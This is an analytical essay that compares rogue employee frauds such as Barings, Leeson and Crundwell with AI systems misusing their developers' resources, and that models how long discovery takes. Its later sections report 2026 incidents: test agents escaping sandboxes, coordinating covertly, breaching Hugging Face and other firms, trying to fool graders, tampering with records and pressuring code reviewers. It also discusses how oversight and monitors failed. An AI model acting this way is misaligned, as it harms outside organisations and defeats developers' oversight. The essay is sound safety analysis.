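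Developers have also accepted some costs. Anthropic says it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 without waiting for its competitors, and at a reasonable cost to the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its 2023 policy. Customers and governments may prefer a developer with a good safety record, in which case restraint can raise v instead of lowering it.

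This commercial restraint works best against failures that are frequent enough for the firm to notice and cheap enough for it to pay for. If the shop's agent improved until it wrongly paid only one refund in 500, the errors would cost $6,000 a month and the $20,000 of checks would no longer be worth it. Judged on refunds alone, the shop would be right to drop the checks. But it would learn little from 10,000 correct refunds about whether the agent would misuse a much larger opportunity, and other people would bear most of the harm from a disaster on that scale.

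### Do these incentives favour misaligned systems?

The decision rule does not reward an AI system for having a hidden aim. Customers pay for working code and correct refunds, and they would leave if they noticed a system sabotaging its work or stealing. Commercial pressure therefore discourages misalignment that customers can notice.

A misaligned system that did good work while it waited for an opportunity would receive the same compute, copies and access as an honest system of equal ability. Even some misconduct might not drive customers away. If an agent spent 1 per cent of its running time on its own purposes, its work would cost about 1 per cent more, and few customers could distinguish that increase from the ordinary differences between models.

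The incentives might further favour misaligned systems because an agent gets more done if it doesn't stop to ask. If customers prefer models that rarely interrupt them, developers have a reason to train for that, and a model could learn to continue in cases where it should have asked. Customers also dislike agents that exceed their instructions, so good training might teach the model when to ask.

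Developers also use AI to build AI. Anthropic warns in its policy that systems widely used inside a developer could influence how it trains their successors, and even the evidence it uses to judge their safety. According to The Decoder, Anthropic is concerned that rare misalignment could compound as models build other models. A misaligned model could use this work to pass on its aims, which an ordinary useful model would have no reason to do. The developer would have the same commercial motive to give either model the work, because it wants faster research.

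## How long have rogue traders and fraudsters drawn on their employers?

Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 after sending its Singapore futures business about twice the group's own capital. Nick Leeson, the trader who ran that business, seemed to be one of the bank's most profitable employees, but he had lost money every year he worked there. An AI developer that rewards good results with more compute and fewer checks could make a similar mistake with a misaligned system. Frauds by employees offer some evidence of how long the developer might take to notice.

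Distance does not explain how Leeson lasted more than two and a half years. His managers in London and Tokyo often spoke to him by telephone, whereas the East India Company's directors waited months for news of their captains.

### Leeson's real and reported results

The official account of the case is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), based on an inquiry at the Bank of England. Leeson declined to help the inquiry, and the investigators could not determine his motives.

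Leeson traded futures, contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Exchanges in Osaka and Singapore both offered futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, sometimes at slightly different prices. Barings let Leeson buy on the cheaper exchange, sell the same amount on the more expensive one, and reverse both trades when the gap closed. If the Nikkei fell, he would lose on one exchange roughly what he gained on the other, so the business carried little risk.

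In practice he made huge one-way bets on Japanese shares and bonds. He also sold options, which Barings had never allowed him to do. He put the losses in an account that he left out of his reports to London, and credited false profits to the accounts that London saw. *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, reprints the inquiry's comparison of his reported and actual results.

| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual loss | Total loss so far |
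|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

### Why London kept sending money

A futures exchange requires traders to deposit cash, called margin, and to add more when their positions lose value, so Leeson needed more cash as his losses grew. He first used spare margin that customers had deposited with Barings. By early 1994 this was no longer enough, and he began asking London for dollars without linking them to particular customers, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), a summary of a later court judgment.

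By the end of 1994, London and Tokyo had sent the Singapore business $354 million. They sent another $835 million in the next two months. The Independent puts the total at £742 million, more than twice the group's recorded capital of about £350 million.

Leeson's reported profits made these requests easier to accept. Net profits at the Singapore futures business rose tenfold in 1993, which protected him from outside interference, according to Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed*. His reported profit for 1994 was more than a quarter of the £102 million pre-tax profit in the group's draft accounts, and his managers proposed a $720,000 bonus for him. The chairman, Peter Baring, told the inquiry he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising".

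Leeson could also use the supposed business to explain why he needed the cash, because trading large matched amounts on two exchanges requires margin on both, even when the overall risk is small. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) describes the authorised trading as camouflage because managers already expected large volumes, profits and calls for cash.

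The obvious weakness in the story was that larger rivals could have copied a simple trade with almost no risk, so it should not have earned so much for long. The deputy chairman recalled that managers had asked whether somebody else could do the same, but only "in very general terms".

Nobody investigated Leeson partly because of his apparent success and partly because managers disagreed about who supervised him. Two managers in Singapore thought London supervised his trading. Mary Walz, a senior manager in London, thought a colleague in Tokyo handled it from day to day, and he thought she did. A trader who seemed less profitable might also have escaped scrutiny, but he would have had more trouble explaining why he needed twice the bank's capital.

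### The warnings and the collapse

In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors warned that Leeson ran both the trading and the back office, which records and settles trades. They called this "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended taking four duties away from him. A manager promised that Leeson would give them up at once, but Leeson kept all four.

From that November, the requests for dollars were usually for a round sum, split equally between customers and the bank's own trading. The two amounts could hardly have matched by chance day after day. The group treasurer noticed and distrusted the figures, but blamed poor bookkeeping. The chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told MPs that Barings appeared to be lending customers more than £300 million while holding only about £31 million of collateral from them (Hansard, 1995). The bank's credit committee never formally reviewed the loans.

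On 11 January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote to Barings about a shortfall of about $116 million in the hidden account. A manager let Leeson draft the reply. Later that month the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, asked Barings about its positions. Outside auditors also found a discrepancy of about $82 million, which Leeson could not explain to their satisfaction for two weeks, according to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*.

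An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January, and Japanese shares fell. Leeson's options already exposed him to a large fall, but he bet on a recovery by buying Nikkei futures on a huge scale. By the end he held about half of all outstanding March contracts. In early February he briefly won back everything he had lost since the new year. The markets then moved against all his positions, and a quarter of the final loss came on a single day.

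Sources disagree about how late Barings could still have saved itself. *Not Just One Man* says the bank was doomed by the end of January. The Independent reported that Singapore's inspectors thought that, until February, timely action could probably have prevented the collapse, because losses at the end of January were only a quarter of the final amount. A quarter of £827 million is about £207 million, well below the bank's capital, so the inspectors seem to be right, provided Barings could have sold Leeson's positions without much further loss.

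The Bank of England tried to arrange a rescue over the last weekend of February, but its team kept finding more losses, according to the South China Morning Post's *The final bid to save Barings*. Administrators took over on 26 February. Closing Leeson's positions brought the total loss to £927 million.

Barings' Singapore business later sued its former auditors, Deloitte & Touche, for missing the fraud. The High Court found the auditors negligent but, because of Barings' own failings, cut the damages by 50 per cent for the earliest losses and 80 per cent for those of early 1994. It awarded nothing for losses after April 1994 because, by then, payments from Barings in London were keeping the fraud going.

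### Five other cases

Leeson's fraud was short compared with some others. The losses given here for Daiwa, Sumitomo, Allfirst and Société Générale are the final totals those companies or their owners reported.

| Employee and host | Duration | Loss | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Leeson, Barings | 2 years 7 months, 1992–1995 | £827 million before closing costs | Staff from London could not reconcile his accounts, and he fled |
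| Toshihide Iguchi, Daiwa Bank, New York | About 11 years, 1984–1995 | $1.1 billion | He confessed in a letter to the bank's president |
| Yasuo Hamanaka, Sumitomo Corporation | About 10 years, to 1996 | $2.6 billion | He confessed after regulators had begun asking about his copper trading |
| John Rusnak, Allfirst, Baltimore | About 5 years, 1997–2002 | $691 million | Back-office staff tried to confirm his trades and could not |
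| Jérôme Kerviel, Société Générale | About 3 years, 2005–2008 | €4.9 billion | Control staff questioned a trade that its supposed counterparty did not recognise |
| Rita Crundwell, City of Dixon, Illinois | Nearly 21 years, 1990–2011 | $53.7 million | A colleague covering for her asked for all the city's bank statements |

These cases are famous because they were unusually large or long, so their average duration would be a poor guide to how long frauds usually last. They show that an employer can miss a fraud for a decade or more. Daiwa might have taken longer to discover Iguchi's fraud if he had not written his letter.

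Leeson, Iguchi and Crundwell all handled some of the records that should have exposed them. As Dixon's comptroller, Crundwell managed all the city's finances. According to *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, she moved city money into an account in the city's name that only she controlled, and gave the auditors false paperwork. Dixon had fewer than 16,000 people, and she took about $3,400 per resident.

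Crundwell was able to keep taking money without any apparent success. The city was short of cash throughout, and she told its council that the economy and late payments from the state were to blame. Her colleagues trusted her because she had worked there since high school. In 2011 she took 12 weeks of unpaid leave on top of four weeks of paid holiday, and the colleague who took over her work found the account.

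A developer could try something similar by giving an AI agent's job to a different system for a while. Another copy of the same model would be a poor choice because it might share the first one's aims.

A rogue trader may have to hide profits as well as losses. At the end of 2007, Kerviel was concealing a profit of about €1.4 billion, because a gain that large would have revealed how much he was risking.

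### What fraud investigators find

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, collects less famous cases. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), it asked its members to describe the largest fraud by an employee, manager or owner that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories.

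The median fraud lasted 12 months and cost the organisation $104,000. The mean loss was much higher, at $1,457,000, because a few cases were very large. Tips from employees, customers and others exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, about three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method.

Frauds found by automated transaction monitoring had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 24 months for those the organisation learned of from the police. Monitoring may find frauds faster, or it may mostly catch the kinds that are easy to find.

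Ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months and took $50,000, while owners and executives lasted 23 months and took $475,000. The figures do not show how much of this gap comes from senior people being harder to question and how much from their access to more money. An AI agent that gained authority at work might get both advantages.

The survey leaves out undiscovered frauds, unfinished investigations and cases in which nobody identified the culprit. Suppose that a fifth of all frauds were never discovered, and that the median time to discovery for the rest was 12 months. Half of all frauds would then be discovered within about 17 months. If more than half were never discovered, there would be no median time to discovery for frauds as a whole.

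The survey could also overstate the typical duration, because each investigator reported their largest case, and larger frauds tend to have lasted longer. Its figure of 12 months is therefore reasonable for serious frauds that investigators solve, but may not hold for the average fraud.

### A model of discovery

The simplest model assumes that an undiscovered fraud always has the same chance of discovery in the next month, however long it has already lasted. If λ is the discovery rate per year, the share of frauds still undiscovered after t years is

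e^(−λt)

If half of the frauds are still undiscovered after one year, λ is about 0.69, and each fraud has about a 5.6 per cent chance of being discovered each month. The number undiscovered halves every year, so 1/32 of them, or about 3 per cent, remain after five years.

| Time before discovery | Share of ACFE's cases | Share with a constant discovery rate | Median loss in ACFE's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
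| Up to 6 months | 33% | 29% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | 21% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | 15% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | 10% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | 13% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | 6% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | 3% | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | 3% | $1,115,000 |

The model fits fairly well for such a simple one. The uneven figures for the second year probably come from investigators rounding to two years. But the model predicts too few long frauds and fits the extreme cases very badly. With a constant rate, only about one fraud in two million would last as long as Crundwell's.

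A likely explanation is that some people are much harder to catch than others. Suppose that 19 out of 20 frauds have a median duration of 11 months, and that the rest, whose perpetrators are better placed to avoid detection, have a median of five years. The overall median would still be about 12 months, and nearly 5 per cent of frauds would last more than five years, as in ACFE's survey. About one in 370 would last 21 years or more. If this explanation is right, a high average discovery rate shouldn't reassure a developer much, because a capable AI system with control over its own records might belong to the small group that is hard to catch.

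The simple model also fits groups poorly. If each of three conspirators independently risked discovery at the usual rate, the median would fall from 12 months to four. ACFE found a median of 12 months whether a fraud involved one person, two, or three or more. Groups of three or more took $324,000, against $55,000 for a person acting alone. Accomplices may protect each other, for instance when one approves what another takes. But ACFE asked investigators for their largest case, so its data may also leave out groups that were caught early. Either way, a developer should not assume that many copies of a misaligned model would be discovered sooner than one.

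### Growth while nobody notices

The amount at stake may grow while the fraud continues. Suppose it starts at A and grows at a rate g, so that it reaches A × e^(gt) after t years. To find its expected size at discovery, multiply that amount by the chance of discovery at each moment, λe^(−λt), and add up the results over all future time. If g is less than λ, the answer is

A × λ / (λ − g)

If g is equal to λ or greater, the sum has no limit.

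The formula is easier to use with doubling times. If half of all frauds are discovered within M months and the amount doubles every D months, the expected size is D / (D − M) times the starting amount.

| The amount doubles every | Expected size at discovery, with a 12-month median |
|---|---|
| 36 months | 1.5 times the start |
| 24 months | 2 times |
| 18 months | 3 times |
| 13 months | 13 times |
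| 12 months or less | No limit |

A typical fraud need not become enormous even when there is no limit. If the amount taken doubles every six months, half of all frauds are discovered before it has quadrupled. Each further year halves the number of undiscovered frauds but quadruples the amount each has taken, so their combined total doubles. A few very long frauds therefore dominate the average.

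Crundwell took about $181,000 in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008, so her yearly takings doubled about every 41 months. If the median fraud lasts 12 months, one growing at that rate has an expected final size of only 1.4 times its starting size. Her takings reached 32 times their starting level because she went uncaught for so long. Leeson's total losses grew ninefold during 1994, doubling about every four months. That doubling time is far shorter than the 12-month median, so the expected size at his growth rate has no limit.

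Real frauds are limited by how much money the employer has. At their 1994 pace, Leeson's losses would have exceeded the bank's £350 million of capital before the end of March 1995. The earthquake and his reaction to it made that happen several weeks sooner. Crundwell's takings peaked in 2008, when Dixon was already cutting services to pay its bills.

Larger amounts are also easier to notice, so the discovery rate doesn't stay constant. Suppose it rises in proportion to the amount, doubling whenever the amount doubles. The expected size at discovery is then

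A × (1 + g / λ)

where λ is now the discovery rate at the start. This is finite however fast the amount grows. For a fraud that doubles every six months and begins with a 12-month median, the expected size is three times the start.

Barings shows how a host can lose this protection. Managers in London did not become much more suspicious as Leeson's requests for money grew, because they believed he was running a business that would have needed large sums. The treasurer distrusted the requests and visited Singapore twice in February 1995, but by then the losses were growing daily.

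A misaligned AI system could probably increase its use of compute much faster than Leeson increased his losses, since starting another copy takes little time. Its chance of going unnoticed would depend on whether the developer's checks became stricter as usage grew. If the system's official work gave it a good reason to need more chips every month, the developer might see a steep rise in usage as a sign of progress.

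### Draining an employer without controlling it

None of the six employees gained lasting control of their employer. Leeson could get the bank's London office to send him hundreds of millions of pounds, but only for what London believed was the bank's own business. He could not choose the bank's directors or make it keep paying once they knew the truth. He also did not keep the money, most of which went to the traders on the other side of his bets. The size of a rogue trader's loss is therefore a better measure of the damage to the employer than of the power the trader gained.

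Crundwell is a better comparison for an AI system trying to acquire its own resources, because she turned the city's money into property. She owned about 400 horses, two homes and a horse farm in Dixon, and a house in Florida. But American courts could order all of it seized, and by her sentencing in February 2013 federal marshals had raised more than $12 million by selling some of it.

She also came closest to steering her employer. She sat in the meetings where Dixon set its budget, and the city cut its spending partly because of the thefts she was hiding. The council members still voted on the budget, but they relied on her figures. An AI system that prepared the accounts for a company's executives would have a similar influence until somebody checked the accounts against another source.

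As far as anyone knows, none of these people wanted to take over a bank or a city, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about an AI system that wanted to. Their methods would also have been of limited use for a takeover. Leeson and Crundwell got money by making everything look normal, but ruling an institution requires other people to accept new orders, which is hard to arrange in secret. Leeson's method also destroyed the bank that supplied his money. An AI system that drew on its developer this way would need to take resources slowly, or move them out of reach before the developer ran out.

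## What have AI systems taken without permission, and how soon were they found?

The median fraud in the ACFE's survey lasted 12 months before anyone discovered it. The best-documented cases of AI agents exceeding their permissions were discovered sooner, after a few days to about three months, but the agents worked much faster than a dishonest employee could. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands there, they had administrator access to several groups of servers. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents were responsible.

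### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack that August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how much the models could do.

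About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended flaw cannot be used to break into 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack.

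### Early signs, May to July

Agents in the sandboxes could all fetch software packages from a shared server run by OpenAI, and the server itself could reach the internet. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the server asking other agents for a file it needed. Others found such notes and wrote their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to get online.

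Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and accessing the internet when it should not have. In July, the security incident responders still did not understand why this mattered.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff on call traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on until 4 July, when they overloaded the server and it failed. Staff discovered the break-in only then. They took the server offline, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

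Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI's staff did respond to the last one, though, by revoking the agents' credentials and pausing some tests. But they focused on securing the server and did not yet understand the wider danger in the agents' behaviour. Barings' treasurer made a similar mistake when he blamed Leeson's odd figures on poor bookkeeping.

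### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and had a new message board that evening. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

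Within hours these agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive this grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not have one, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

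One agent organised much of this work and sent hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and shared them on the message board. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show how the grading worked. Early on 11 July one of them found a way to make the company's servers disclose private files, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands there. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack.

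They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also took over a server that somebody had rented from the cloud company Modal and stored files in a stranger's account at another company.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July.

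OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's research systems again. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its clusters, and unusual activity on the package server set off an alert. Staff who investigated found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

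### Breaches in Anthropic's and the British government's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic started on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 runs, and by the next day had found six in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The breaches affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the two organisations the company had managed to reach had not noticed the breaches.

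Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the tests, the machines were online. The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on each time.
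- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems.
- A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Mythos 5 also tried several ways to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an account. It failed and managed without one. The sum would have been tiny, but the agent was seeking money of its own because its task seemed to require it.

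Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal and considers the breaches closer to operational failures than to misalignment. That seems fair where Claude had good reason to think everything around it was part of the exercise. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic says kept going because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge. Anthropic reports the model reasoning this way in only two of the four runs.

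The third organisation to report such behaviour was Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The attempts took place between 25 and 28 July, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, and failed without causing any known harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, which came from 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

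In the most serious sequence, an agent pressed a software project's code reviewers to run malicious code. When they questioned it, the agent altered earlier records and considered returning under another identity, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. The project's maintainer rejected the code. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

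What these agents had permission to do is less clear. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had deliberately given them internet access and had not explicitly told them what they must not do with it. But OpenAI said that its model's two actions broke the test's instructions. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but was still surprised by the agents' initiative.

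### How long discovery took

| Case (2026) | What the agents used | Scale | Time to discovery | Who noticed | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training runs, from May | Package server, internet access | Not published | Staff saw signs in late May, and OpenAI grasped their importance about 8 weeks later | An internal team | To finish blocked tasks |
| OpenAI's package server, from 26 June | Administrator access | One server, which failed on 4 July | 1 day to the first alert, 9 days to the break-in | A monitoring tool, then staff investigating the failure | To pass ExploitGym |
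| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Servers, credentials, private data | About 700 agents, 41 servers | About 2 days until Hugging Face shut them out, 9 until OpenAI identified them | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | To learn how ExploitGym scored them |
| OpenAI's research systems, 13–19 July | Administrator access, stored credentials | One cluster | Up to 6 days | A monitoring tool | Unclear |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Other organisations' systems and data | 3 organisations, 6 of 141,006 runs | About 3 months for the earliest | Anthropic | To find the flag |
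| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | Internet access | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Up to 3 days | AISI's network monitoring | To solve a security challenge |

The delays had little to do with how well the agents hid. Anthropic had the records of its April runs all along and found every breach within about a day of looking. People at OpenAI saw agents breaking the rules at almost the same time as the agents first got online, but the company took 55 days to connect such behaviour with a break-in at another firm.

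OpenAI has software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after using the incident to improve its monitoring, so it is probably too favorable. A day's warning would still have been enough to stop the attack if staff had acted on it, but they had not acted on the alert of 27 June.

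These six cases can't show how long discovery typically takes, partly because the table leaves out undiscovered cases. Anthropic found its breaches only because OpenAI had announced one, and two of the victims might never have known. All six cases also come from training or testing, where developers keep full records. Agents working for ordinary customers may misbehave less often, since few customers ask them to break into anything, but those customers may also be less likely to read the records.

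### What the agents wanted

METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour. Most had several motives. Ninety-seven were interested in the scorer or its code, 89 in solutions or records of earlier runs, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive about twice as often as finding solutions or records.

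OpenAI's summary emphasizes the agents' search for solutions more than METR does. METR's view fits the timing better, because the agents already had the correct flags two days before the attack and were trying to make them look legitimate. OpenAI agrees that many of them continued for this reason. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

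The evidence on motives is weaker than the exact numbers make it seem. METR had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it relied on AI agents to read them and did not have time to check their classifications closely. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and warned that their summaries might be too charitable. It found no sign that they had lied, but could not rule it out. Barings had a similar problem when it let Leeson draft the reply to the Singapore exchange.

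Agents also tampered with the evidence. At least a fifth were clearly interested in altering the records of their own runs, and about 7 per cent of the records contained false entries. The false entries METR found were small, obvious tests meant to deceive the automated scorer. METR saw very little reasoning about how to hide from people, but it did find agents giving malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions when uploading them to Hugging Face. Skilful tampering would have been harder to spot, so the record is most reliable about agents that were not trying hard to hide.

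### AI agents and fraudulent employees

A developer has some advantages over an employer. OpenAI could reconstruct most of what hundreds of agents did and why, whereas Barings could not replay Leeson's decisions. OpenAI could also remove the culprits more thoroughly than a bank can. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, although six days later it found another version still running.

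These advantages matter only after somebody starts looking, and agents can do a great deal before then. They went from one Hugging Face server to 41 in about two days, which is more than five doublings, while Leeson's losses took about four months to double once. Identifying the culprit took nine days, which is very fast for a fraud investigation, but the attack had been over for a week by then.

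Agents were also much less likely than employees to report each other. Tips exposed more of the frauds in the ACFE's survey than any other method. In METR's 1,300 records, between three and six agents considered telling a human about the hacking, and none did. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A few complained on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the right ones to tell. A developer could give agents an easy way to report misconduct and train them to use it.

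A minority of the agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes some that called the attack unethical and left, and an exchange in which one agent vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Others had doubts but dropped them when told to proceed. One had decided it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

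Replacing a suspect may also work less well with AI agents. It worked with Crundwell because the colleague who filled in for her was honest. When an agent on the message board had nearly used up its budget, it gave its notes to a new agent with the same task, which continued the work on a larger scale. The new agent was probably another copy of the same model, but switching to a different model may not help either, since GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in. On 19 July, agents running yet another OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access.

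### Permissions, resources and power

There is clear evidence that AI agents have exceeded their permissions. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents often knew they were doing so. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." What the agents were permitted to do is less clear in AISI's tests and in the Anthropic runs where Claude believed it was in a simulation.

There is also good evidence that agents used their host's resources for their own purposes. They attacked another company during running time that OpenAI had given them for a test, and used OpenAI's server to organise the attack. They then began using other people's servers, accounts and credentials. OpenAI withheld the size of the agents' compute budgets, so the amount they diverted is not public. By OpenAI's account, the agents used Hugging Face's servers to collect data and credentials and to gain further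 access. That is much less than running extra copies of themselves there, which would have required the model's weights.

Almost everything the agents took was a means of passing a test, and the record does not show them seeking lasting power. Several gave up their own runs to help others pass. The agent that organised much of the work seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face when it found no link to its target there. The agents were pursuing a good score, though OpenAI had not intended that aim and calls their behaviour misaligned.

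Some of the agents' actions would still suit a system that wanted more. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in infrastructure or credentials in general, beyond any immediate use. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and the agents rebuilt their message board within about two days of losing it. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, because it had agreed with OpenAI to leave that question out. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that in her own view the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get.

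## Does support stop when misconduct is discovered?

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work and later restarted most of it. Developers, customers and investors can withdraw support from AI systems at four levels, but withdrawing it at any one level leaves something running.

| Response | What stops | What continues | Did it happen by early December 2026? |
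|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping one agent | A single copy's work | Other copies of the same model | Yes, many times |
| Withdrawing a model | Its release, and perhaps the developer's own use of it | The developer's other models, including successors | Yes, for a few unreleased models |
| Pausing a company's training | Work on better models | Customers' use of existing models | Yes, for days or weeks |
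| Reducing investment across the industry | Growth in compute | Hardware already installed | Not on any large scale |

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff reviewed these runs one by one to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

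OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August, 39 days after the company had identified its agents, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that had taken part in the attack, in either update.

Misconduct was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI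 told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the attack probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring is a larger, permanent expense and uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as running the models it monitors. If OpenAI's compute grew as fast as the capacity of the world's largest data centre, which has doubled every seven months, less than two months' growth would cover the monitoring.

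The monitoring came with a new rule. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, staff had seen agents exchanging messages through a server the agents had broken into, and had let the test continue.

On 20 September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping all training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some of them escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

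OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, so the public had no chance to object beforehand. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that the day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

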